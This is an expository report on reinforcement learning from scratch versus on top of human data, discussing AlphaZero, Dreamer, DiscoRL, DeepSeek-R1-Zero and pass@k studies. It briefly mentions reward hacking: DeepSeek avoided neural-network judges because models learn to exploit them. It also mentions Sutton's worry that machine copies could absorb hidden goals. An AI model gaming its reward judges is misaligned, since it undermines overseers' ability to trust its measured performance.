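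The younger children who joined later gave Nicaraguan Sign Language much of its grammar. Ann Senghas and her colleagues asked signers to describe a cartoon in which a character rolls down a street. Hearing Nicaraguans usually gesture the rolling and the descent in a single movement, and many of the first pupils did the same. The later pupils mostly used one sign for rolling and another for going down. Separate signs make the language more powerful, because ten signs for ways of moving and ten for directions give a hundred combinations.

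Nobody taught these children to sign, so people can acquire a language without learning it from those who already have one. But the children needed a community, with daily contact, something to say to each other and younger pupils who learned the signs as their first real language. They also had human brains, and they could start from home signs and hearing people's gestures. According to Caltech Magazine's *Talking the Talk*, the philosopher Fiona Cowie thinks that imitation also started the first languages. People would have imitated sounds such as thunder or a hyena's laugh, and the imitations would have grown more abstract until they became words.

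Deaf Nicaraguans who never joined the signing community show what one person can achieve alone. In 2011 Elizabet Spaepen and her colleagues reported on four such adults, who had only their home signs. They had jobs, earned money and lived among people who could count. But when there were more than three objects, they didn't reliably hold up the right number of fingers or lay out a matching number of objects. Counting would surely have been useful to them, and they had decades to invent it.

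These adults weren't completely alone, and there are only four of them. So-called feral children had even less contact with other people, but they usually also suffered severe neglect, so their difficulties don't show what a healthy learner could do. No ethical experiment could settle the question.

### Why human abilities took off

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, thinks human abilities grew so fast because people pass some of what they know to the next generation, so learning within one lifetime can accumulate. When an ordinary animal dies, everything it has learned is lost. Pope gives this explanation while arguing that nobody should expect AI to make a sudden jump of the same kind.

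He supports this with a rough calculation. If a brain updates itself twice a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion updates, while evolution makes one per generation. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn enters the culture, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as evolution. The figure is only illustrative, since it depends on one brain update being worth at least as much as a generation of natural selection. Much of what a person learns is also useless to others or already known to them.

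In *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, Jan Kulveit calls Pope's history somewhere between "speculative" and "wrong". Other animals pass on more than genes: parents teach their young, the young imitate their parents, and beavers leave dams behind. Kulveit and others ask why no other species built a civilisation if the ability to transmit knowledge was the only obstacle. He suggests that early humans may already have been able to pass on plenty of information but lacked something specific, such as symbolic language. Fire and better cooperation may also have mattered.

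Kulveit also warns against inferring the cause from modern people, because human genes have been evolving alongside human culture for roughly ten thousand generations. Children now learn from others far better than young chimpanzees do, but this ability could be a result of culture as well as its cause. Similarly, a chihuahua's loyalty is not evidence that its wolf ancestors were unusually loyal.

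Pope's defenders can reply that the amount of information passed on matters. A young chimpanzee can learn from its elders how to fish for termites, but each generation ends up with about the same skills as the last, so the species' advantage stays fixed. If each generation can pass on more than it received, the advantage keeps growing. This answers the question about other species, but it leaves open why only humans began to pass on more than they received.

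The archaeological record is inconclusive. A commenter on Kulveit's post says that Neanderthal stone tools stayed the same for 500,000 years, while our own species' technology improved faster and faster. This overstates the contrast, since Neanderthals adopted new ways of flaking stone and made glue from birch bark. Another commenter regards culture as necessary but not sufficient, and notes that *Homo sapiens* existed for nearly 300,000 years before anyone farmed. Farming then began independently in several regions, which is hard to explain by a single lucky invention. Human brains also changed, and are now about three times the size of chimpanzee brains.

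In *Beyond social learning*, Singh, Acerbi and colleagues argue more generally that researchers have focused too much on copying, and that cumulative culture depends just as much on flexible thinking and on how often learners meet.

The dispute matters for machines because Pope's account favors the premise more than Kulveit's does. If lifetime learning was already powerful and death was the main obstacle, as Pope argues, a program that keeps running and never forgets could do without culture. If Kulveit is right, such a program might still lack something early humans needed that nobody has identified.

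### Humanity as a learner with no teacher

In the discussion of his *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes pointed out that humans invented language, science and technology from scratch, without textbooks from an older civilisation. A critic replied that people don't become good problem solvers without plenty of examples to imitate. The critic knew of brilliant people with little schooling, but of none who had been feral children.

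Byrnes and the critic are both right, because Byrnes is talking about humanity as a whole, which had no outside teacher, while the critic is talking about individual people, nearly all of whom had many teachers. Byrnes's example shows that brains like ours can produce science without being given answers from outside, which is an important point against the view that learning must begin with imitation. But it is evidence about a population over thousands of generations, and Byrnes himself spoke of what a collaborative group could invent.

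Imitation can't be the whole explanation either, since somebody had to hunt the first seal. New knowledge enters a culture when someone tries, notices or works out something within their own lifetime. So a weaker version of the premise still holds, that individuals can take the next step if others have taught them the previous ones. Newton could not have started with what Archimedes knew and worked out everything in between by himself, but he could learn it from others.

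### Whether reward drives learning from others

In 2005 Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and young children how to get a prize out of a box. The demonstration included useless actions, such as poking a stick into a hole at the top. When the box was transparent and the poking visibly did nothing, the chimpanzees mostly skipped it, while the children kept copying it. The chimpanzees' approach was more sensible for getting the prize, but a child who copies apparently pointless steps will also wash and rest the manioc, and skipping those steps would lead to poisoned meals.

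The prize can't explain why the children copied the useless steps. Another reward might, if children enjoy doing things as others do or want to please an adult. Such social drives would be part of what a learner inherits. Reward could then determine whom a child watches and whether she joins in, but she would still learn most of what to do from the demonstration. Watching someone open the 15-step lock gives her 30 bits of information (two for each choice among four options), while a pass-or-fail reward gives her at most one bit.

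If people learn this way, the claim about RL becomes more plausible but less ambitious. A learner that pursues rewards could, within one lifetime, master what people know, provided others have already worked most of it out and are there to learn from. A language model meets this condition by training on human text. For Ineffable's backers, accepting the condition would remove the most distinctive part of the plan.

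A population of programs could take the place of human teachers. In his interview with Patel, Sutton said that copying what one machine has learned into the next would be much more important than learning from people. He also imagines a machine sending out copies of itself to study different subjects and report back, but warns that what the copies learn could contain viruses or hidden goals, and that a mind that absorbs it could be destroyed. Unlike a single learner with no backup, a population can lose a few members this way and continue from the others.

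## What agents trained from scratch by reward have achieved

Evidence from people is hard to interpret because everyone inherits a good deal and learns from others. An engineer can test the claim more cleanly with a program by starting it with random parameters, withholding human examples and seeing how much it learns from reward.

### Nine hours of chess

AlphaZero is the classic success of this kind. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a neural network that takes a position and produces two outputs. One is a probability for every legal move, and the other is a value from −1 to +1 that estimates how the game will end. Both are useless at first. The program improves by repeating three steps:

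1. Before each move, it simulates 800 lines of play. It favours moves that the network thinks likely, that have led to positions of high value, or that it has rarely tried.
2. It picks a move with a probability proportional to the number of simulations that began with it. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends with a result z, which is −1, 0 or +1.
3. It adjusts the network to reduce

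loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + a small penalty for large parameters.

Here v is the network's value for the position, p(a) is its probability for move a, and π(a) is the share of simulations that began with that move. If the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the search spends 160, 560 and 80 simulations on them, the shares are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, so the update raises the second move's probability. If v was 0.1 and the player to move won, the first term is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81, and the update raises v.

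The search plays better than the network alone because it looks ahead and sometimes reaches finished games, whose results are certain. Each update brings the network's play closer to the search's, and the next search starts from a better network.

| Game | Training games | Training time | Result of a 100-game match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses against Stockfish |
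| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses against Elmo |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | 60 wins and 40 losses against an earlier DeepMind program |

AlphaZero beat Stockfish and Elmo, champion programs that already played better than people. It found the twelve most popular human chess openings by itself. It examined 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so it didn't win by searching more.

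AlphaZero needed far more practice than a person could get. It played 44 million games of chess, about 200 times the 219,000 that someone would play at ten games a day for sixty years. Google ran these games in parallel on about 5,000 of its AI chips.

The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero with first showing that a program can be both general and strong, but only the method was general, since a separate network learned each game from scratch. AlphaZero also used the exact rules of each game to search through possible moves, and nobody has such rules for most problems outside games. OpenAI Five used no such search when it beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019. It had played about 45,000 years' worth of games against itself, with extra rewards during the games for things like collecting gold.

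### A diamond in Minecraft

Dreamer learns its own model of how its world works, mostly from images, and practises on the model's predictions before it acts. In Minecraft, its task was to collect a diamond, which requires gathering wood, making a series of tools up to an iron pickaxe, and then searching deep underground. Every episode took place in a new, randomly generated world, so Dreamer couldn't memorise a route.

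Hafner and colleagues trained ten copies of Dreamer for 100 million steps each, and all ten found at least one diamond. None of the three other RL programs they ran found one. Dreamer used the same settings as on more than 150 other tasks, which is unusual because engineers often have to tune an RL program for each new problem.

But even by the end of training, it found a diamond in only 0.4 percent of episodes, or about 1 in 250. Since an episode can last 30 minutes, finding one could take as much as 125 hours of play on average. Its average reward was 9.1, so it typically reached about nine of the twelve milestones that earned a point.

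Scientific American (2025) reports Hafner's estimate that Dreamer needs about nine days of continuous play to find a first diamond. That figure matches the 8.9 days for which the computer ran, but it ran 64 copies of the game at once. At the game's 20 steps a second, 100 million steps take 58 days. (Hafner's preprint says about 100 days, which doesn't fit this speed.)

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) reports that experienced players take about 20 minutes, or some 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to get a diamond in Minecraft. Dreamer trained for about 4,000 times as long. This comparison is unfair to Dreamer because it leaves out the hours those players spent learning the game, and novices take longer. But Dreamer played an easier version, with ready-made crafting commands and blocks that broke more quickly.

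*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* also presents the next program in the series, Dreamer 4, which no longer learns from scratch. It learned from 2,500 hours of recorded human play, without interacting with the game during training. The paper's reason is that a half-trained robot can do damage, and that someone has to reset the scene and supply rewards as it works. Minecraft poses none of these problems, so the earlier result gives little evidence of how a program would cope with them.

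### Two hours of Atari

Since 2019, researchers have used a test called Atari 100k to measure how quickly programs learn. A program gets 400,000 frames of each of 26 Atari games, which is 1.85 hours of play. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) describes this as roughly the time a person needs to become reasonably good. The usual measure is

human-normalised score = (program − random play) / (person − random play),

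so 0 percent is no better than pressing buttons at random and 100 percent equals the person. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists the reference scores, which come from a professional games tester and date from 2015. *NASDAQ* (2026), which presents a new program of that name, repeats Dreamer's results. For the first nine games in alphabetical order they work out as follows.

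| Game | Random play | Person | Dreamer | Human-normalised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alien | 228 | 7,128 | 1,118 | 13% |
| Amidar | 6 | 1,720 | 97 | 5% |
| Assault | 222 | 742 | 683 | 89% |
| Asterix | 210 | 8,503 | 1,062 | 10% |
| Bank Heist | 14 | 753 | 398 | 52% |
| Battle Zone | 2,360 | 37,188 | 20,300 | 52% |
| Boxing | 0.1 | 12.1 | 82 | 683% |
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 10 | 29% |
| Chopper Command | 811 | 7,388 | 2,222 | 21% |

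Dreamer beat the person at only one of these nine games, Boxing. Its mean over the nine is still 106 percent, above the human level, while its median is 29 percent. Claims of "human-level" play on this test therefore depend a lot on which average the researchers report.

Other programs have done better. In 2021, EfficientZero became the first program whose median score over all 26 games exceeded the human score. In July 2025, *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* named EfficientZero's successor, EfficientZero V2, as the best. Both programs search ahead, as AlphaZero does, but they use a model they have learned. Hafner and colleagues object that the original EfficientZero restarted levels early, which gave it more varied experience and makes its scores hard to compare with those of other programs.

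The best programs now match or beat a person with two hours of practice on average, but recent programs still do badly at some games. On Alien, *NASDAQ* reports 728 points for an improved version of Rainbow, a method from 2017, and 1,183 for its own program. The best program in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) scores 1,205 on Alien and 292 on Amidar, both about 15 percent of the way from random play to the human score.

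With more practice, programs far outscore the human tester on some games. After 200 million frames, or 39 days of play, Dreamer scored 384 on Breakout against the tester's 30. But it scored 0 on Pitfall and less than half the tester's score on Montezuma's Revenge, two games with rare rewards. According to *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), some programs average more than 10,000 percent of the human reference score but remain well below human world records. The tester's score is an easy target for a program that has played for weeks, though record holders may have practised for years.

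### What players know before they start

The person in the Atari test had two hours with each game, plus a lifetime of earlier experience. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much such experience helps. They built a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an angry pink creature, fetches a key and opens a door. Then they redrew it in ways that hid familiar cues but left the underlying game unchanged. A different group of 120 people played each version, without instructions.

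| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Key, door and dangers drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Dangers drawn as coins and ice cream, key and door as dangers | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space filled with textures that resemble platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Plain blocks hidden among many decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Textured background, with every platform and ladder drawn differently | 7.6 | 14.8 |
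| All these cues hidden | 20 | 40 |

Nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door in the original version, but only 42 of the 120 did in the version with plain blocks. People did worse when they lost a general expectation, such as that distinct objects are worth visiting or that things that look alike behave alike, than when they lost a specific one, such as the meaning of a key. When all the cues were gone, people wandered almost at random, and so many gave up that the researchers had to raise the pay. The 20 minutes may therefore understate the difficulty.

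The RL program couldn't solve this game, so Dubey and colleagues gave it a smaller one, with a curiosity reward to help it explore. People finished the small game in about 3,000 key presses, or 6,500 when it was redrawn without familiar cues. The program needed about 4 million either way. In further tests on the small game, the program slowed down only when similar things no longer looked alike, and then it took about twice as long. The researchers attributed this to its type of network, which treats similar patches of an image in the same way. These averages include only the runs that succeeded.

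Hiding the cues thus reduced the program's disadvantage from about 1,300-fold to 600-fold. Even if people slowed elevenfold on the small game, as they did on the large one when every cue was hidden, the program would still need more than 100 times as many key presses. Some of the remaining gap must come from knowledge that the experiment left intact, such as how gravity works and that games have goals. Some may also come from people having a better way of learning, but the experiment can't separate the two.

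Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another small game, human players saw a princess and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random earned almost four times as much because it found rewards hidden elsewhere.

### Ninety unfamiliar games

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues tried to build such knowledge into a program called EMPA (*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, 2021). They compared it with 300 people on 90 simple games in which every object was drawn as a plain coloured block. In one game, the player has to push boxes into holes to reach a key that unlocks the exit.

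EMPA assumes that a game consists of kinds of objects, rules for what happens when two kinds touch, and conditions for winning and losing. After each step, it gives more weight to the rules that best explain what it has seen. It then plans to touch kinds of objects it hasn't touched before, because it has the most to learn from them. Once it has learned enough, it simulates the game to look for a way to win.

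The score for learning efficiency was

efficiency = (levels completed / levels in the game) × (levels completed / steps taken).

A player who finishes all five levels in 1,000 steps gets an efficiency score of 1 × 5/1,000 = 0.005, and one who needs 100,000 steps scores a hundredth of that. EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the 90 games. DDQN, an RL program that started from scratch, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. It also touched deadly objects hundreds or thousands of times before it learned to avoid them, while people touched them a few times.

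DDQN dates from 2015 and Rainbow from 2017, though Rainbow did no better on average. People usually finished within 1,000 actions, when both programs were still acting at random. Later programs learn Atari games much faster, so these ratios are probably too large for the best methods today.

EMPA did not learn from scratch. It received a list of the objects on the screen and their positions, and its engineers had written down every type of rule it could consider. All 90 games also used the same description language as EMPA's guesses. With ten kinds of objects, that language can describe more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ games. If all are equally likely, picking out the right one takes about 125 bits. Watching objects move and collide can quickly supply this information, whereas learning it from a pass-or-fail reward would take at least 125 attempts.

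Tsividis and colleagues leave open where people get this kind of knowledge, and whether a machine could acquire it purely from experience. That gap gives defenders of the claim their best argument. An adult who learns a new game in two minutes already has twenty years of experience from the same lifetime, or roughly 117,000 waking hours, while DDQN started with none. The fairer comparison would be with a program that had trained for a long time on many tasks before being given a new one. Dreamer didn't provide that comparison, because Hafner and colleagues trained it from scratch for each task.

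### Robots and reactors

The best evidence that such programs can work outside games comes from a 2022 experiment in which Philipp Wu, Hafner and their colleagues used Dreamer to control a four-legged robot. The robot started on its back and learned to roll over, stand up and walk forward in about an hour, without a simulator or human examples. When the researchers then pushed it, it learned within ten minutes to withstand the pushes or get up again.

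The robot took an hour, not much longer than a newborn zebra takes, but the researchers had made its task easier. They divided the reward into stages, so that the robot earned points first for being upright, then for straightening its legs and only then for moving forward. It also practised on a floor where falling did little harm. The zebra does more, since it runs over rough ground and keeps up with its mother.

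Engineers train RL programs in simulation when failure is expensive. *SwarmRL* mentions programs that control the magnetic fields around the plasma in a tokamak, a type of fusion reactor. DeepMind's program learned this in a simulator in 2022 and then ran on a real reactor in Switzerland. Physicists had already put the equations of plasma physics into the simulator, so the program didn't have to discover them.

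### What the engineers supplied

Although none of these RL programs saw human examples, all of them had human help.

| Program | Information and rewards | Fresh starts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaZero | Exact rules for looking ahead, inputs arranged like the board, a score at the end | A new game after each result |
| Dreamer in Minecraft | A point for each of twelve milestones, counts of items carried, simple crafting commands | A new world after each death or 30 minutes |
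| Atari programs | The game's own score, reduced grey images, each action repeated four times | A new game after each loss |
| The walking robot | A reward in stages, measurements from its joints | None needed, because it could get up by itself |

Some of this help doesn't weaken the claim, because a general learner may inherit a learning rule. A network design or a setting that works on 150 tasks is part of such a learner. AlphaZero likewise used the same search settings for all its games, except that it scaled its exploration noise to the typical number of legal moves in each.

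The rewards are harder to dismiss. Dreamer gets a point for making a wooden pickaxe, which is a step towards a diamond, and someone had to know the way to a diamond to choose those points. Engineers also adjust rewards to suit the learner. *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) reduces every Atari reward to −1, 0 or +1. This common practice makes learning steadier, but it hides the difference between a small prize and a large one.

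Hafner and colleagues also had to fix the Minecraft task. The version they started from ended an episode as soon as the player broke the diamond ore, often before the player had picked up the diamond and earned the reward. They found faults like this by having people play the game. They could not have found this one by training an agent, because the agent would have learned only that breaking the ore earns no reward.

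Fresh starts matter most for the claim about a single life. Dreamer's 100 million steps count as one lifetime by this report's definition, because one learner went through them without a break. But that learner started again in a new world at least 2,700 times without losing anything, and it acted in 64 worlds at once. No animal or breakable robot learns under these conditions.

### A learning rule that machines discovered

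Engineers also supplied the learning rules, which came from decades of research. Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) asked in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* whether a machine could find such a rule from data. At the time it was unclear whether a search could replace even basic ideas like value functions. *disco rl* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) presented DiscoRL, which did better than the rules people had designed.

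DiscoRL finds a learning rule using an inner loop and an outer loop. In the inner loop, many agents start from random parameters and play many different games. Each agent's network outputs a policy and predictions whose meaning the designers don't specify. A second network, the meta-network, takes the agent's actions, predictions and rewards as input and outputs targets, and the agent adjusts its policy and predictions towards them. The outer loop changes the meta-network so that agents trained on its targets earn more reward. After this training, the meta-network stays fixed and serves as the learning rule for new agents.

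The resulting rule beat all existing rules on the full set of Atari games and did well on games not used in the search. The agents learned to make useful predictions that nobody had specified. According to Oh and colleagues, these predictions reflected events some way ahead, such as large rewards or moments when the agent would be unsure what to do.

DiscoRL can be read as strong support for the view of Silver and Singh, who both worked on it, because a search guided throughout by reward produced a better learning method than experts had. But the search drew on the lifetimes of many agents, so it supports the evolutionary reading of the claim. An agent that learns with the finished rule inherits the results of those lifetimes. The experiment does not show a single agent improving its own learning rule to this extent within its lifetime.

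The DiscoRL result fits better with the premise that a learner doesn't need to inherit anything specific to its problem. Since the rule works in unfamiliar games, most of what agents inherit through it must be general. The outer loop that finds the rule also needs to run only once, and then any number of agents can use the rule. Before DiscoRL, human researchers did the same job by hand, trying one algorithm after another and keeping those that worked. Every success in this section therefore depended on an outer loop, run by either people or a program.

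### Language and open-ended science

None of these agents learned a human language. The closest attempts use a guessing game in which one program sees an object and sends a few symbols to another, which has to pick out the object. Both get a reward if the second program picks correctly. Programs often invent codes that work almost perfectly. But in 2017, Satwik Kottur and his colleagues found that the codes did not combine symbols for shape, colour and so on as people combine words, unless the researchers restricted the programs' vocabulary and memory. Deaf children in Nicaragua created a language with much richer structure in a few years. Even a perfect private code would not be an existing language such as Spanish, because a learner has to hear which sounds other people use for "bread" and can't work them out from its own rewards.

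Training from scratch has produced scientific discoveries on questions with a clear score. One is DiscoRL's learning rule. Another is a method for multiplying matrices, or grids of numbers. In 2022, DeepMind's AlphaTensor found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices with 47 multiplications instead of the 49 required by Volker Strassen's 1969 method. The new method works only in arithmetic limited to the numbers 0 and 1, and nobody has shown that 47 is the minimum. *SwarmRL* therefore overstates the result when it says that RL solved a 50-year-old open question about the most efficient way to multiply matrices. AlphaTensor also learned partly from examples that its engineers generated by computer, so reward wasn't its only source of information.

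In both cases people had chosen the question and could check any answer automatically. A biologist who wonders why some mice resist an infection has to decide what to measure, design experiments that take months and notice when they are asking the wrong question. An agent that began with random parameters would also have to learn what a mouse is. AlphaZero could play 44 million games of chess in training, but this agent couldn't run a months-long experiment that many times, and no one has an exact simulator of a mouse for it to use instead.

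## Reward training on top of human data

A pretrained language model contains a good deal of information about mice, infections and experiments before it gets its first reward. After pretraining, AI companies now train most leading models on practice problems and reward correct answers. These models can do far more than the agents trained from scratch, but what their success shows about learning in one lifetime depends on which part of training counts as the lifetime.

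### Which part of training is the lifetime

Byrnes's 2021 essay *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* starts with a program that learns to play Pac-Man. An inner algorithm chooses moves based on the screen, and an outer algorithm edits the inner one to improve its play. Evolution is likewise an outer algorithm, and the brain runs the inner algorithm that evolution produced. Some researchers therefore expect engineers to reach general intelligence as evolution did, through a huge search that finds an intelligent inner algorithm nobody designed.

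Byrnes thinks this is unlikely and prefers a different comparison, in which engineers take the place of evolution.

| In people | Byrnes's comparison | The evolutionary comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evolution | Engineers writing the code | Training |
| The genome | The code | The trained parameters |
| Learning in one lifetime | Training | Learning from text in the context window |

A model's context window is the text it can take into account at one time, including the conversation so far and any notes it has written. The model's parameters usually stay fixed once people start to use it, so anything it learns after that has to be in this text.

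Byrnes's main objection to the evolutionary comparison is that engineers would have to solve the same problem twice. Suppose a learner expects demand to fall when prices rise, and then reads that many studies find no job losses from minimum wages. It needs a subtler understanding that fits both the expectation and the studies, and that it can build on later. A person works this out in the same way whether studying or doing a job. For a language model, gradient descent can do it during training by changing the parameters. After training, the model would need a second method, which gradient descent would have to have produced, and it would have to store the result in temporary activations.

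Training also puts little pressure on a model to become a good learner. A model quizzed on a biology textbook does best if it already knows the contents, and then it doesn't need to learn anything from the book. Evolution avoided this problem because the genome is too small to store the book's contents. Byrnes also expected a search over whole learners to be too slow. If each candidate took months to build up its knowledge, engineers would get only dozens of bits of information from the results, enough to tune a few settings of a learner they had designed themselves.

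One of his arguments is now weaker because DiscoRL, an automated search, has produced a competitive learning algorithm. He had pointed out that people invented every well-known learning algorithm and that automated searches had not produced competitive ones. Engineers did still write the gradient descent that DiscoRL's agents use.

Critics replied that people may also have two learning systems. According to one theory, sleep turns the day's experiences into lasting changes in synapses, so learning within a day may rely on something else. Collins's participants fit the two-system view, since they used working memory while slower habits formed. If evolution solved the problem with two systems, a company might too. Another critic saw no reason a trained model couldn't eventually learn to change its own parameters.

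Karpathy describes pretraining as a crude form of evolution, but pretraining passes on far more than a genome does. The language model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, which at one byte each take up about 860 times as much space as the human genome. They store facts about Paris and methods from calculus as well as a general ability to learn, so pretraining gives a model what humans get from evolution, school and libraries.

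Both comparisons count against the strong claim about reward. If training is the lifetime, the learner got most of its knowledge from human text, so it learned from a great many people and from signals other than reward. If the context window is the lifetime, the learner inherits nearly everything and rarely receives a numerical reward.

### Learning with fixed parameters

Meta-reinforcement learning turns the evolutionary comparison into a precise training method. An outer loop trains a network on many tasks and scores it on a whole life in each, so that early mistakes can pay off if they teach it something. The aim is to find the parameters θ that maximise

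E[ R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T ], with each action drawn from π_θ(action | everything observed so far in this life).

E is the average over tasks, and T is the length of a life. The network's memory starts empty in each new life, while θ stays the same throughout. Any improvement during a life must therefore come from what the network holds in memory.

In a simple example, one of two levers always gives a reward of 1 and the other gives nothing. Each life lasts ten pulls, and the rewarding lever is chosen at random for each life. A network that always pulls the left lever gets an average total reward of 5. One that repeats a lever after a reward and switches after a failure averages 9.5, so the outer loop favours it. After training, this network can find the right lever in a new life with no change to its parameters. It learns from reward within one lifetime, but it does so using a learning rule that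 the outer loop found.

In 2016, groups at OpenAI and DeepMind independently trained networks in this way to choose between levers with uncertain payoffs. A learning rule that keeps working for millions of steps is much harder to find. Some researchers have tried to get one by training a network to imitate records of another program's learning, hoping it will copy the learning process and not just the resulting skill.

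Byrnes doubts that this has ever worked. If someone watches a friend discover a monster's weak point in a video game and then beats the monster quickly, they have learned about the monster, but their speed doesn't show how well they learn. He suggests cutting off the record before the teacher reaches its best performance and checking whether the student improves beyond that point. One critic cited a published graph as evidence of such improvement but later admitted misreading it. Another reader trained a small network to imitate 50 steps of a standard rule for choosing levers, and the network kept learning up to step 100. That rule needs little more than a running count of payoffs for each lever, so the result doesn't show that a network could imitate a brain's learning over years.

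### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the clearest test of what reward adds to pretraining. Companies normally train a pretrained model on worked solutions before they use RL. DeepSeek skipped that stage for a model called R1-Zero.

At each training step, the program took 32 questions in mathematics, programming and logic, and generated 16 answers to each. Simple rules checked whether the final answer was right, or whether a piece of code passed its tests. A second reward, with equal weight, went to answers that kept the reasoning separate from the result. DeepSeek avoided using another neural network as the judge because it had found that models learn to exploit such judges. The update was GRPO, which gives each answer a score called its advantage:

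advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If one of 16 answers is right and earns 1, and the other 15 earn 0, the average is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.24. The right answer gets an advantage of 3.9 and each wrong one gets −0.26. Every word in an answer gets the same advantage, just as every move in one of Karpathy's Pong games gets the same score.

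R1-Zero's success rate on AIME 2024, a difficult competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent over 10,400 training steps. It reached 86.7 percent when the researchers took the most common of several answers. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) gives the 77.9 percent result as 71.0 percent, the figure DeepSeek originally published.

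The model's answers also became much longer, although the reward did not depend on length. It increasingly checked earlier steps and tried other approaches, and at one stage the word "wait" suddenly became common. But R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and was weak at writing and general questions. For the finished R1 model, DeepSeek trained it on thousands of examples of readable reasoning before the RL and on further examples afterwards.

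R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers in training, 24 times as many as a person would produce by solving ten problems a day for sixty years. Checking each answer provided at most one bit of information, and less when the question was easy or hopeless, so all the checks together provided at most 0.67 megabytes. DeepSeek had pretrained the base model on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Reward made a large difference to what the model could do, but it can't have supplied much of the mathematics.

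### What 256 attempts reveal

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether reward training teaches models to solve new problems or only makes them better at finding solutions they could already produce. They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

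pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a test has two problems, A and B. Before RL, a model solves A in 10 percent of attempts and B in 2 percent. RL raises its success rate on A to 90 percent but lowers its success rate on B to 0.

| Average over the two problems | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 256 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before RL | 6% | 42% | 99.7% |
| After RL | 45% | 50% | 50% |

The trained model is much better with a single attempt, but with 256 attempts the original model solves twice as many problems.

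Yue and colleagues found this pattern across several families of models. Models trained by RL were ahead when k was small, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was ahead by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. The base models could also generate the trained models' solutions with reasonable probability. Six RL algorithms gave similar results.

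Lucky guesses can inflate this measure. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone who guessed at random 256 times would have a 23 percent chance of hitting the right answer at least once. A model with more varied answers benefits more from such luck, which could favour base models. To check, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the models could solve. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such questions, and the trained model to 23 of 25. They also found the same pattern in programming, where guessing is unlikely to pass all the tests.

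The study is good evidence that much of what R1-Zero and similar models do was already within reach of the pretrained model. Some base models checked and revised their own reasoning before any reward training. But a base model that gets one answer right in 256 attempts hasn't solved the problem in the ordinary sense, since someone with the answer key has to pick out the right attempt. RL makes the model succeed reliably on problems it used to solve only occasionally, and a person who improved that much would say they had learned something.

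The results also don't show that reward can only sharpen existing abilities. AlphaZero's first network practically never produced strong chess. As it improved, good moves that had been extremely unlikely became common, and they led to positions where it could discover better ones. Yue and colleagues don't claim that the limit is permanent, and they suggest trying to overcome it with more training, better exploration and tasks in which a model interacts with its surroundings over many turns.

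ProRL, a 2025 NVIDIA project, trained a model for longer and on a wider range of tasks, including logic puzzles. The resulting model solved some problems that the starting model had failed in every attempt, and it improved most where the starting model had been weakest. This is the best-known reply to Yue and colleagues, and it makes a strict version of their conclusion hard to defend. However, the starting model was small and had already learned from solutions written by DeepSeek's R1, so ProRL was further than R1-Zero from learning by reward alone.

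### Why impossible problems teach nothing

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains why ordinary RL may stall at the limit of a model's abilities. If all 16 of the model's answers to a question are wrong, every reward equals the group's average, so GRPO sets every advantage to zero and the model learns nothing from the question. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, all 16 answers will be wrong 98.4 percent of the time.

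To fix this, they found these problems and gave the model a little help. In each of three rounds, they gave the model up to 256 attempts at every training problem and picked 20 near the limit of what it could do. A stronger model wrote worked solutions to those 20. The learner trained on these solutions, then did RL on problems of suitable difficulty. They repeated the experiment with five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters.

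On average, ordinary RL lowered the share of test problems solved within 256 attempts by 0.5 percentage points compared with the base models, in line with the earlier results. The new method raised it by 9.8 points. It used only sixty worked solutions per model, so the gain shows how much a few well-timed demonstrations can help. But part of the gain came from a teacher, so it doesn't show that reward alone would have been enough.

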